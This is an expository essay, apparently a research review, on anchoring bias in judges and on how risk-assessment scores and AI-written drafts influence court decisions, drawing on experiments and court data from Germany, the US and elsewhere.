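Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who first described anchoring in 1974, thought that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it and stop too soon. Suppose a draft in the contract dispute proposed an absurd €5,000. The judge would raise the figure until it seemed acceptable, perhaps at €40,000, and leave it there, although €55,000 or €70,000 would have seemed just as acceptable. This account, called insufficient adjustment, works less well when the anchor is plausible, because nobody has a reason to adjust a figure that already seems acceptable, as Englich (2006) points out in *Blind or Biased?*. Most figures in AI drafts will be plausible.

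The other main account is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. People who consider a figure first test whether it could be right by recalling facts that support it. Those facts then come to mind most easily when they choose their own figure. Suppose the claimant in the contract dispute was slow to find a new supplier but also lost two regular customers. A judge who considers €40,000 thinks of the delay, while a judge who considers €70,000 thinks of the customers.

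Englich and two colleagues had lawyers roll dice to set a prosecutor's demand in a shoplifting case. Before passing sentence, the lawyers classified words on a screen as incriminating or exculpatory. Those who had rolled a high demand recognised the incriminating words much faster than those who had rolled a low one, which suggests they were already thinking about the case against the defendant.

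If anchoring works through selective recall, a draft with reasons should be a stronger anchor than a bare number. A judge who sees only "€40,000" has to find the supporting facts, whereas a four-page draft sets them out. Selective recall is also harder to correct for than insufficient adjustment. A judge who knows that people adjust too little can move further from the draft's figure, but will still weigh a lopsided selection of facts if they remember mainly those the draft relied on.

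Both accounts are in doubt. If people stop adjusting too soon, giving them less time should leave them closer to the anchor, but four studies with 898 people found no such effect (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025, *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*). Harris and colleagues (2019) could not replicate one of the key results behind the other account, selective recall.

According to a newer theory, an anchor distorts only people's sense of the scale they are answering on. People who have just estimated a raccoon's weight give lower estimates of a giraffe's weight, but not of its height. If this theory is right, the draft's €40,000 could lower the award without changing what the judge thinks of the evidence.

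### American judges and numbers they should have ignored

In the best-known American experiment, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgment, including anchoring. They found a significant effect for all five (*Inside the Judicial Mind*, 2001).

*Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) describes an anchoring test in which judges read about a plaintiff badly injured by a delivery truck. The defendant admitted liability, so the judges only had to set the damages. Half of them first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case on the ground that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The motion was frivolous and nearly all of them denied it. The judges in this half then awarded an average of $882,000, while those who had not seen the motion awarded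 an average of $1,249,000. The motion moved the average award about 31% of the way towards $75,000.

In a later version, the judges learned what the plaintiff had asked for in settlement talks, which they had to disregard under the rules of evidence. A demand of $175,000 lowered their awards and a demand of $10 million raised them. A judge who strikes out a draft's reasoning on damages and starts again is in a similar position, because they still remember the figure they rejected.

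The largest shift occurred when administrative law judges set damages for the mental anguish of a woman whose supervisor had racially abused and then dismissed her. In one version of the case, she mentioned a similar plaintiff on a "court TV show". In the other, she added that this plaintiff had won $415,300, and the median award rose from $6,250 to $50,000. Asking the judges to explain their awards did not reduce the effect, which is evidence against the idea that having to give reasons protects judges from anchors.

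Rachlinski and colleagues concede that most of these numbers could have been informative. A defendant who says a claim is worth less than $75,000 may sincerely believe it is weak, and a judge might reasonably consider that. To rule this out, they tested a number with no bearing on the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Bizarre Effects of Anchoring* reports that they asked 526 judges to fine a bar for breaking a noise ordinance. Half the judges read about "Roadhouse 58" and half about "Roadhouse 11,866", each supposedly named after its street address. The median fines were $1,000 and $1,683 respectively, and seven judges set the fine at exactly $11,866. The difference only just reached statistical significance, so the evidence that meaningless numbers anchor judges is weaker than the evidence for numbers that look relevant.

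Some anchors are a normal part of a ruling. Judges in the 2015 experiments awarded more when they knew the law capped the damages. In the contract dispute, a draft that correctly mentioned the cap might therefore raise an award that would otherwise have been well below the cap. Judges also gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years, and their sentences depended on which of two cases they decided first. A judge who works through a queue of drafts may carry a figure over from one draft to the next.

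### German lawyers and loaded dice

Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack went further in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006) by using sentencing demands that courts should disregard. In their first study, a journalist asked some legal professionals whether the sentence in a rape case would be higher or lower than one year, and asked others the same question about three years. Those asked about three years gave sentences 32% longer, according to The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges*.

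In the next study, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience sentenced a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The prosecutor demanded either three or nine months on probation, and the participants were explicitly told that the number was random. Their decisions ranged from acquittal to 12 months on probation, and the average sentence was longer when the demand was nine months.

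In the third study, junior lawyers rolled dice to set the prosecutor's demand themselves, which was meant to remove any doubt that it was random. The researchers had loaded the dice to give a three or a nine, and the lawyers wrote the result into the questionnaire as the demand. Their sentences ranged from one to 12 months on probation, and the nine again led to longer ones. Afterwards, 79% said the dice had been irrelevant to their decision.

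Expertise and experience did not reduce the effect in these studies. In related work that Englich reviews, criminal law specialists felt more certain of their sentences than other lawyers but were just as easy to anchor. Certainty was unrelated to how far the anchor moved them.

There are several reasons not to rely on the famous dice study. It had only 52 participants, none of them judges. Rachlinski and colleagues suspect that the procedure was so strange that participants did not take the task seriously. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a statistical summary of 2,601 results from all fields, finds a large average effect, but a smaller one or none when the anchor is a random number. These doubts matter less for AI drafts, because their figures are not random and do not appear to be.

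In a follow-up, Englich and Rost used the shoplifting case to compare the influence of numbers and arguments. Some participants read the three defence arguments that experienced judges had rated strongest, and others read the three rated weakest. The prosecutor's demand affected the sentence but the quality of the arguments did not, even though participants could tell strong arguments from weak ones. A judge might likewise recognise that a draft's reasoning on damages is poor and still award an amount close to its figure.

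### The average effect in legal experiments

Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, combined 29 studies with a total of 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them judges, lawyers or law students. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. If judges sentencing the same defendant typically differed from their average by ten months, a d of 0.5 would mean that the anchor had moved the average by five months.

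When the researchers compared people who saw an anchor with a control group who saw none, d was 0.58, or about six months in this example. When they compared a high anchor with a low one, d was 0.91, or about nine months. For AI drafts, the comparison with a control group shows how much a draft might change a decision the judge would otherwise have made alone. The comparison of high and low anchors is closer to measuring how much the outcome depends on which draft the judge receives.

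Both figures are probably too high. Journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones, and Bystranowski and colleagues found signs that small or null results were missing. Their correction lowers the effects to 0.40 and 0.62, or about four and six months, though they warn that such corrections are uncertain. The results also varied considerably between studies.

| | Anchor compared with no anchor | High anchor compared with low anchor |
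|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| All participants, corrected for missing studies | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Laypeople | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Legal professionals and law students | 0.49 | 0.84 |

Judges have better reasons than most people to resist an irrelevant number, including knowledge of awards in similar cases, but in experiments so far, legal training has reduced the effect modestly at most. The professionals were less affected than laypeople in both comparisons, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Even if the differences are real, the effect on professionals was more than three-quarters as large as the effect on laypeople.

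### Two demands instead of one

Most of these experiments gave the judge one salient number, but a real judge usually hears one from each side. Englich and her colleagues thought the side that speaks first has an advantage. In German trials, the prosecution speaks first. In one of their experiments, the prosecution's demand had no effect if the defence's demand came first.

Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) tested this on a much larger scale in *Combined Anchoring*. They published their predictions and method of analysis in advance, so they could not choose whichever analysis gave the best result. They gave 475 German law students a file on a man who had killed another with a bottle in a bar. The students read police, medical and witness reports, the relevant law and both closing speeches, then set a prison sentence. The researchers varied the two demands and their order. The table shows the average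 sentences in months.

| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Sentence when prosecution came first | Sentence when defence came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Both demands affected the sentence, and their order made no difference. Each extra month the prosecution demanded added about nine days to the sentence, and each extra month the defence demanded added about 11. This experiment is better evidence on order than the earlier one because of its size and published plan. However, the students could go back to either demand before deciding, as a judge can with a draft, and this may have hidden an order effect that would appear if they had heard each speech only once.

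People's responses differed widely, which the averages don't show. When the demands were far apart, sentences varied much more, which suggests that some students followed the prosecution, others followed the defence, and few settled on a midpoint. If AI drafts work the same way, some judges may adopt the draft's figure almost unchanged while others ignore it, and the court's average would not describe either group.

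Unlike participants in many earlier experiments, the students also did not have to say whether each demand was too high or too low. Imhoff and Nickolaus object that no real judge has to answer that question, and they cite an experiment in which anchoring disappeared when it was left out. But a judge reviewing a draft does have to answer a similar question, since checking a proposed €40,000 means asking whether it is too much or too little. In the experiments that Bystranowski and colleagues combined, asking the question made no reliable difference.

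### Sentences in real courts

Studies of real cases find the same pattern but cannot easily explain it. Lin analysed 520 sentences in China and found that prosecutors' recommendations markedly influenced prison terms, fines and probation periods. The influence could be weaker when the court changed the conviction or took a different view of the circumstances, or when the defendant had a lawyer.

Prosecutors recommend longer sentences for worse crimes, so a sentence that matches the recommendation does not prove anchoring. A judge who gives six years after a recommendation of six may have been anchored, or may have read the file and agreed. Nobody knows what the judge would have decided without the recommendation. The cases in which the influence weakened do not settle the matter, because a sensible judge would depart from a recommendation for robbery after a conviction only for theft, whether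 or not anchoring exists.

Mistaken recommendations avoid this problem, because an arithmetical error is unrelated to how serious the crime was. Rachlinski and colleagues cite a study of trial judges in Maryland, where officials had filled in some sentencing forms incorrectly and so produced the wrong recommendations, which still influenced the sentences. This is good evidence that a number can affect real sentences for no good reason. It is weaker evidence of anchoring in particular, because a judge who did not notice the error may simply have trusted the form, as a judge with automation bias trusts a machine. Risk scores, which judges also receive as numbers, raise the same difficulty.

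### From a number to a whole draft

The experiments apply most directly to the figures in an AI draft, such as the sentence, the damages or the costs the loser must pay. The American motion to dismiss and the German sentencing demands give a rough idea of how far such figures could move judges. Each moved the average decision by around a third of the change in the anchor. Outlandish numbers, such as the television award and the street address, moved decisions much less in proportion.

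If a plausible draft had the same effect, a judge who would have awarded €70,000 unaided would award about €61,000 after reading a draft that proposed €40,000. A fall to €45,000 would be an extreme case, but even this smaller reduction leaves the claimant with €9,000 less. The true effect of a draft could be larger, because it comes with reasons and the judge can accept it by doing nothing, or smaller, because the judge also has the parties' own figures to compare it with, as the German students did.

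A pull towards the draft is not always harmful. Bystranowski and colleagues suggest giving judges the average award in similar cases, so that a relevant number replaces arbitrary ones. A draft could do the same if its figure came from a sound survey of past awards, but a figure taken from the claimant's demand would only strengthen the demand's effect as an anchor.

The experiments provide much less evidence about how anchors affect decisions on liability or a witness's honesty, because most of them settled such questions in advance and asked only for a number. The truck's owner had admitted liability, and the German students read that everyone agreed the killing was manslaughter. In two of the studies by Röseler and colleagues, anchoring vanished when people answered on a visual scale or chose between two options instead of giving a number, which suggests that it may be weak for yes-or-no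 questions.

There are hints that a number can affect more than the amount awarded. Englich cites research in which a higher claim for damages also made mock jurors think it more likely that the defendant had caused the injury. But the jurors were laypeople, and Bystranowski and colleagues cite one of the same experiments as evidence that a higher claim does not make the injury seem more severe. If an AI draft concludes that the defendant's witness lied, that conclusion and the arguments for it may influence the judge, but they contain no figure that an experiment of this kind could vary.

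## What judges have done with risk scores

Experiments with invented cases show that a number can influence a judge's decision. The record of risk scores shows how judges have used algorithmic advice in real cases over many years. Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that courts in 28 states used risk scores at sentencing by 2019. In the main studies of these tools, judges often departed from the advice, which is evidence against the view that judges will sign whatever a machine gives them.

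### What the judge sees

A risk score usually comes from a short checklist that assigns points to facts about the defendant. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is meant to help US judges decide, soon after an arrest, whether to release someone until trial. It uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and to give a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) list the points in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a talk about a trial of the tool. For the risk of missing court, another pending charge adds one point, an earlier conviction adds one, and a single missed court date in the past two years adds two. A defendant with all three has four points, which gives a score of 4 out of 6.

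In Dane County, Wisconsin, where the trial took place, the judge received a printout with the scores, the facts behind them and an overall recommendation of either a signature bond (release on a signed promise to return) or cash bail (release only after depositing money).

In Virginia, the cover page of the sentencing worksheet shows judges the sentencing range from the state's guidelines and, below it, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". A tick means that the defendant's risk score was low enough for the state to recommend diversion, such as probation instead of jail. The score is on a later page and only ranks the defendant against others, so the judge never learns how likely the defendant is to reoffend.

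### The trial in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the Dane County study as the first randomised trial of a risk score in real court decisions. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the printout to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or time in the area. The analysis covers 1,891 cases from the first year.

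The percentages in this table come from the counts in the trial paper by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), which has the same title as the talk.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Matched when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Matched when the PSA recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
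| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about three cases out of four when the judge saw it (the right-hand column) and in 70% of cases when the judge did not. Agreement was high even without the recommendation because the judge's decision and the checklist's result were often based on the same criminal record, so the right-hand column alone overstates the recommendation's influence. That influence is the difference between the columns, 5.6 percentage points. With a standard error of 2.0 points, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

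The judge disagreed with the PSA in about 30 of every 100 cases without the printout and about 24 with it. This 5.6-point drop is a net reduction of almost one fifth in disagreements. Imai and colleagues nevertheless found little overall effect on the judge's decisions, because they looked at how often the judge chose each kind of bail, which hardly changed. The recommendation seems to have had more effect on which defendants had to pay than on how many did.

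The same reasoning applies to AI drafts. If a court reports that its judges sign 90% of drafts without changing the outcome, the drafts could have influenced nearly all of those outcomes or none of them, because the judges might have reached the same outcomes anyway. To tell the difference, the court would have to know how often judges reach the draft's outcome without seeing it.

Researchers also wanted to know whether the judge decided better with the printout, which is harder to measure. A judge can err by releasing someone who then commits a crime, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe the second mistake directly because it depends on what the person would have done on a signature bond.

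Ben-Michael and colleagues used the random assignment to avoid this problem. Suppose that 700 of every 1,000 defendants would behave well on a signature bond. Because cases received a printout at random, that number should be about the same in both groups. If the judge gives signature bonds to 520 of these people without the printout and to 530 with it, unnecessary cash bail has fallen from 180 people to 170. The difference would still be ten if the true number were 650 or 750, so the researchers can compare the two ways of deciding without knowing the true number.

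The researchers found no significant change in the judge's error rate when the judge saw the PSA printout, and no noticeable improvement in the judge's choices about when to override it. The judge disagreed with the PSA in a quarter of cases, but in this county following it every time would have produced worse decisions, because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well. A language model that the researchers tried in 2024 also did worse than the judge, though current models are much stronger.

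Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that only one judge took part. They also argue that the design may have weakened the judge's response. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who has the printout in only half of the cases may prefer to rely on information available in every case. A judge who received it every day might rely on it more. They support this argument with mathematical models and simulations, so it remains a reasonable suspicion about the Dane County judge. The results are also interim. The trial assigned cases for 30 months, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present their analysis as an illustration of their method.

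### Sentencing in Virginia

In July 2002, Virginia introduced its risk score statewide for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. The legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and a tick on the cover page was meant to show judges which ones.

Stevenson and Doleac measured the tick's influence by comparing defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff. These defendants were very similar, but only those below the cutoff had a tick recommending diversion. Those just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Judges therefore paid attention to the tick, but followed only 44% of the recommendations.

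Judges did not initiate all of these departures. Almost nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, often with a sentence that the prosecutor and the defence have already agreed. The judge must approve the sentence, and both sides bargain with that in mind, but a departure in the data may have started with a prosecutor.

The policy did not reduce the number of people in prison or jail. After the tool was introduced, sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. The state had never recommended longer sentences for the high-scoring group, but judges seem to have treated an empty box as a warning. If an AI draft doesn't mention a cap on damages, the judge in the contract dispute could likewise take that as a sign that no cap applies.

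The tick influenced sentences most in the first two years. Later, the difference in sentences around the cutoff shrank, and in most periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-scoring defendants who received diversion fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. People who grow complacent with a reliable machine show the opposite pattern, relying on it more over time.

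Stevenson and Doleac suggest that training and novelty may have drawn attention to the tool at first, or that judges tried it and did not find it useful. One Virginia judge they quote explained his attitude to it by saying, "I also don't go to psychics." The tool could separate higher-risk from lower-risk groups, but its predictions were weak. Even a more sophisticated model that the researchers built explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

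Judges consistently departed from the score toward leniency when the defendant was young. Youth strongly predicts reoffending, so it adds many points to the score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy. Among defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely than older ones to receive diversion. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the tool raised young people's chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 if judges had always followed its recommendations.

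These judges may have predicted risk well but considered other things too. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites the Virginia study as evidence that a score built around one goal is a poor fit for sentencing, which has several. A judge who overrides an AI draft may likewise have understood it fully but given more weight to something else.

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened the gap between Black and white defendants statewide, though they could not rule out a moderate increase. But in the half of the courts that responded most to the tick, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more willing to overlook a high score when the defendant was white.

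Despite these changes, there was no robust evidence that fewer people reoffended. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also finds no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. Its simulations suggest that strict compliance with the risk scores would have reduced incarceration but led to longer sentences for young people.

### When the machine recommends a decision

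Judges in Kentucky responded much more strongly. They had long been able to see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction.

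Decisions not to set money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of this rise may have come from judges who began considering the predictions only when the policy required it. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases, and adjusted for the rest. In borderline cases, the recommendation by itself still increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%.

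She also looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, such as earlier convictions or missed court dates. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the score added no information. Lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public may blame the judge alone, but if the state had recommended release, the people who designed the recommendation share the blame. Several Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac something similar. This protection could explain why a score meant to lengthen sentences for some sex offenders in Virginia was followed by shorter sentences for people convicted of rape. Judges may have felt safer being lenient when the score was low.

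This protection differs from both automation bias and anchoring. A judge can distrust the tool, form an independent view and still choose the outcome that is easier to defend. Rules that make the judge solely responsible for an AI draft should reduce the temptation to do so. But if the draft comes from a tool the court has approved, a judge may still feel safer signing it than explaining why they departed from it.

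In an earlier study of the same reform, Stevenson found that releases before trial rose only slightly. The two results are compatible because Albright counted bail decisions and Stevenson counted releases, and some people who face money bail pay it and are released. Albright's 30% to 40% is also a relative increase, so the increase in percentage points is smaller.

### Which overrides improve decisions

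Frequent overrides show that judges still made their own decisions, but not that those decisions were good. Green considers most overrides of risk scores harmful, while the judge in Dane County did better than the algorithm would have done alone. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research from several fields that helps to explain the difference.

A study by Kleinberg and colleagues compared bail judges with a machine-learning model the researchers had built. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% predicted risk. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor crimes and to treat low-risk people accused of serious crimes as dangerous. In a simulation, following the model reduced crime by up to 24.7%.

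The law in that setting required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, which makes it fairer to call these decisions mistakes. Stevenson and Doleac still suspect that such studies overestimate judges' errors, since a judge who dislikes jailing teenagers may release them even when the law mentions only risk. The two studies can both be right, because the model was also more sophisticated than the PSA, and one judge may do better than a ten-item checklist while other judges do worse than a good model.

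Judges also differ from one another. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. Cases were assigned at random, so no judge was systematically given easier defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that some judges did better than the algorithm and others did worse. Angelova and her colleagues then went through the case reports and collected details the algorithm had not used, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant was homeless or lived in another state.

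These details helped predict what the better judges would do, but made predictions about the weaker judges less accurate. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although that is a weak predictor of whether someone will miss court or reoffend. Both groups had more information than the machine, and the better judges seem to have picked out what was relevant. The study covered only 62 judges, so its findings are tentative.

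A judge who departs from a risk score may be deferring to a lawyer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Similarly, the judge in the contract dispute could reject the draft's €40,000 because the claimant's lawyer made a strong case for €70,000, and in the court's records this would look the same as an independent override.

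### Laboratory studies with lay people

Laboratory studies of risk scores also find modest effects. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw an algorithm's advice. They changed their predictions in 7% of cases. Green and Chen found that people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than those who did not, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. The recommendations reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but affected the two groups differently when the predicted risk was high.

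The 7% figure is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems, because people have no reason to change a prediction that the algorithm supports. If they initially agreed with it in 70% of cases, changing 7% of all predictions would mean that they switched in almost a quarter of the disagreements, which is close to what happened in Dane County. They had also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which tends to make people less willing to change their minds.

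The participants were lay people with no defendant in front of them, so the results are poor evidence for or against the same behavior in judges. They also had nothing to fear from a wrong prediction, so they did not need the protection that a recommendation gives a judge.

### Whether the evidence rules out over-reliance

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance". They add that the tick's fading influence in Virginia should calm fears that such tools cause automation bias in courts. Their view deserves weight because none of the studies of real courts they review found judges following a risk score as readily as the pilots followed a false fire warning.

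The conclusion rests partly on high override rates, which are not enough to establish it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges in the Dane County trial followed the recommendation 70% of the time when they saw it. According to the trial's own counts, judges agreed with the recommendation 70% of the time without seeing it and 75.5% of the time with the printout. The correction is small, but the higher agreement with the printout is evidence of some influence, whereas the 70% figure alone seems to show independence.

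The stable error rate in Dane County is a better argument against over-reliance, which adds errors, but it is a net figure and could hide some over-reliance. In 1,000 cases, the printout would have led the judge to agree with the machine in about 56 more. If 28 of those changes corrected a mistake and 28 introduced one, the error rate would not change, even though the judge had over-relied on the machine 28 times. When a trial reports only the total, readers cannot tell whether the printout misled the judge in those 28 cases or in none.

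Most of the evidence comes from a few simple tools in American courts. The only randomised trial had one judge and has reported on one year of cases. Only the Virginia data cover a long period, well over a decade, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call for more studies that follow judges for longer. They also cite a 2019 summary of 22 studies, which found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending after courts adopted risk scores, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

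Their review does not cite Albright's study of Kentucky, which found the strongest influence on judges. Including it would have made it harder to describe the effect of these tools as "at most" modest, but would not have overturned their conclusion, because judges who followed a lenient recommendation were not necessarily wrong to do so. It would also have drawn attention to the difference between giving a judge a score and recommending a decision.

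Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose risk scores partly because later events, such as whether a defendant comes to court, provide a check on the prediction. They left out research on tools that generate legal documents, and they note that the correctness of an opinion or an award of damages is much harder to measure. They therefore make no claim about AI drafts, and anyone who cites their review in defence of drafting tools has to show separately that its findings apply to drafts.

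### If the machine had written the ruling

Albright notes that bail judges decide in minutes, yet the judge in Dane County disagreed with the risk-score printout in a quarter of cases. Haste alone evidently does not make judges defer. But critics of AI drafting can reply that rejecting a score takes less work than rejecting a draft.

Figures from Virginia weakly suggest that judges override a recommendation less often when they have to explain why in writing. Judges could ignore a tick for diversion without explanation, because the guidelines then allowed both diversion and the ordinary sentence, but they had to justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines. They followed the tick only 44% of the time and stayed within the guidelines in about 80% of cases. The comparison is rough because the guidelines give a range, into which many sentences would have fallen anyway, and because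 the state monitored compliance with them.

Judges also had an obvious reason to think they had information that a risk score left out. The PSA uses ten facts, while the judge had the police officer's account and sometimes heard about the person's work and family. A language model, however, can read the entire file, and its draft covers the same evidence that the judge has. In the contract dispute, the judge's only extra information may be what they noticed while the witnesses were speaking. It would then make sense for the judge to override less often, but they would also find it harder to recognise when an override is right, because the draft appears to cover everything.

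A risk score does not describe the evidence, so a judge who sees a 4 out of 6 still reads about the arrest in the officer's words. A judge who opens an AI draft gets a first account of the dispute from the draft's summary. The judges who overrode scores in Wisconsin and Virginia had formed a view of the defendant from other sources, but a judge who relies on the draft to learn about the case has no separate view on which to base a disagreement.

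Kentucky's recommendation is closer to an AI draft than any other tool researchers have studied. It proposed a decision, and it influenced judges even when it gave them no new information. An AI draft also gives reasons for the decision, which makes following it easier to defend.

Risk scores lost influence over judges in Virginia, but AI drafts may not. The Virginia judges saved no time by following the score's recommendation, so those who found it unhelpful could ignore it. A judge who stops using AI drafts has to start writing again, so as long as the court has a backlog, even a judge who has lost faith in the tool would have a reason to keep using it.

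## What happens when judges and lawyers work from AI text

An AI draft may influence a judge more than a risk score does, because it gives reasons as well as an outcome and its omissions can be hard to notice. The judge can also accept the draft's decision just by signing it unchanged, whereas a risk score still leaves the judge to decide the case.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. People with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. The extra effort was presumably small compared with the two hours it takes to rewrite the ruling in the contract dispute.

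These are good reasons to expect a draft to influence judges more than a score does. No published experiment appears to have compared the two on the same cases, so the argument depends on research that tests parts of it.

### Writing with a biased assistant

Some of that research concerns people who write with an AI assistant. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write an online post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Another 500 people then rated the opinions in the posts. The assistant's side influenced what people wrote and what they said they believed in a survey afterwards.

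The change in belief matters more for courts than the change in the text. A judge who works through a draft that awards €40,000 might come to believe that €40,000 is the right amount, and could then honestly say that the ruling expresses their own view.

A larger study followed in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), 2,582 people in two experiments wrote about social issues while an assistant suggested biased ways to complete their sentences, and their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. An earlier version, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that most participants were unaware of the bias. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias before or after they wrote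 did not prevent the change.

The biased suggestions also changed people's opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers think this is because people who accept a suggestion are in effect writing the biased view themselves, and writing something can make a person believe it. If they are right, careful editing may not protect a judge as well as supporters of review hope. A judge who spends 40 minutes improving a draft's sentences is more like the people who wrote with the assistant than those who read a ready-made argument, and could end up more convinced by the draft than a judge who signs it after a quick read.

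That is speculative, because the participants were not judges and had no case file or opposing parties to consider. A judge who has heard both sides should be harder to sway than someone writing a post about social media. The surveys also came after a single writing task, so they do not show how long the change lasted.

### Which way a draft leans

Readers' tendency to follow a draft does more harm if drafts are slanted the same way in case after case. Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, looked for such a slant in legal memos that prosecutors use to decide whether to charge someone. Companies already sell AI tools for this work. One company promises a first draft of the charges and says its tool can cut a day's work to an hour.

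The researchers took 20 real police reports about shoplifting, drug possession, and possession with intent to distribute, and made a second version of each with a clear legal flaw, such as unconstitutional police conduct. They then had GPT-3.5 Turbo write more than 140,000 memos, varying the suspect's name and race and the amount of detail in the prompt. Some prompts asked for a prosecutor's analysis and others for a defence lawyer's.

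Pulvino and colleagues found that the model consistently recommended prosecution whatever the suspect's race, although they had expected racial bias. It did so when the evidence was thin, when the police had clearly broken the law, and even when it was prompted for the defence's perspective. An office that tested the model only for racial bias might therefore have approved it.

No prosecutor read these memos, so the study does not show how many people an office would have charged because of them. Pulvino and colleagues predict that automation bias and anchoring would cause the memos' slant to affect charging decisions, which is plausible but untested. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also very old, and current models are far better at legal analysis. The researchers reply that newer models will have default leanings too. They also suggest that a more sensitive model might detect hints about race that the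 older one missed, so racial bias could grow even if another bias shrinks.

A judge who received a slanted draft would usually have some protection, because a defence lawyer would point out the unlawful search. A prosecutor working alone from a memo has no such help, and neither does a court when the defendant never responds.

### The audit of default judgments in Los Angeles

In a default judgment, a court can rule for the claimant without a trial because the defendant did not respond to the lawsuit. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) examines these judgments at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States. Only 6% of defendants in its debt collection cases respond. In the rest, court staff must check whether the claim meets the legal requirements.

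The court sends its staff as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year. The researchers estimate that its attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each request, in which they must verify more than a dozen requirements. The files in the study averaged about 55 pages.

The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts and tries to collect them. Law students trained by a lawyer checked each case against detailed guidelines, and the researchers treated the majority view of three students as correct. They found that 4% of the cases had major defects that should have prevented a judgment, such as a claim filed too late. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the claimant should have corrected first.

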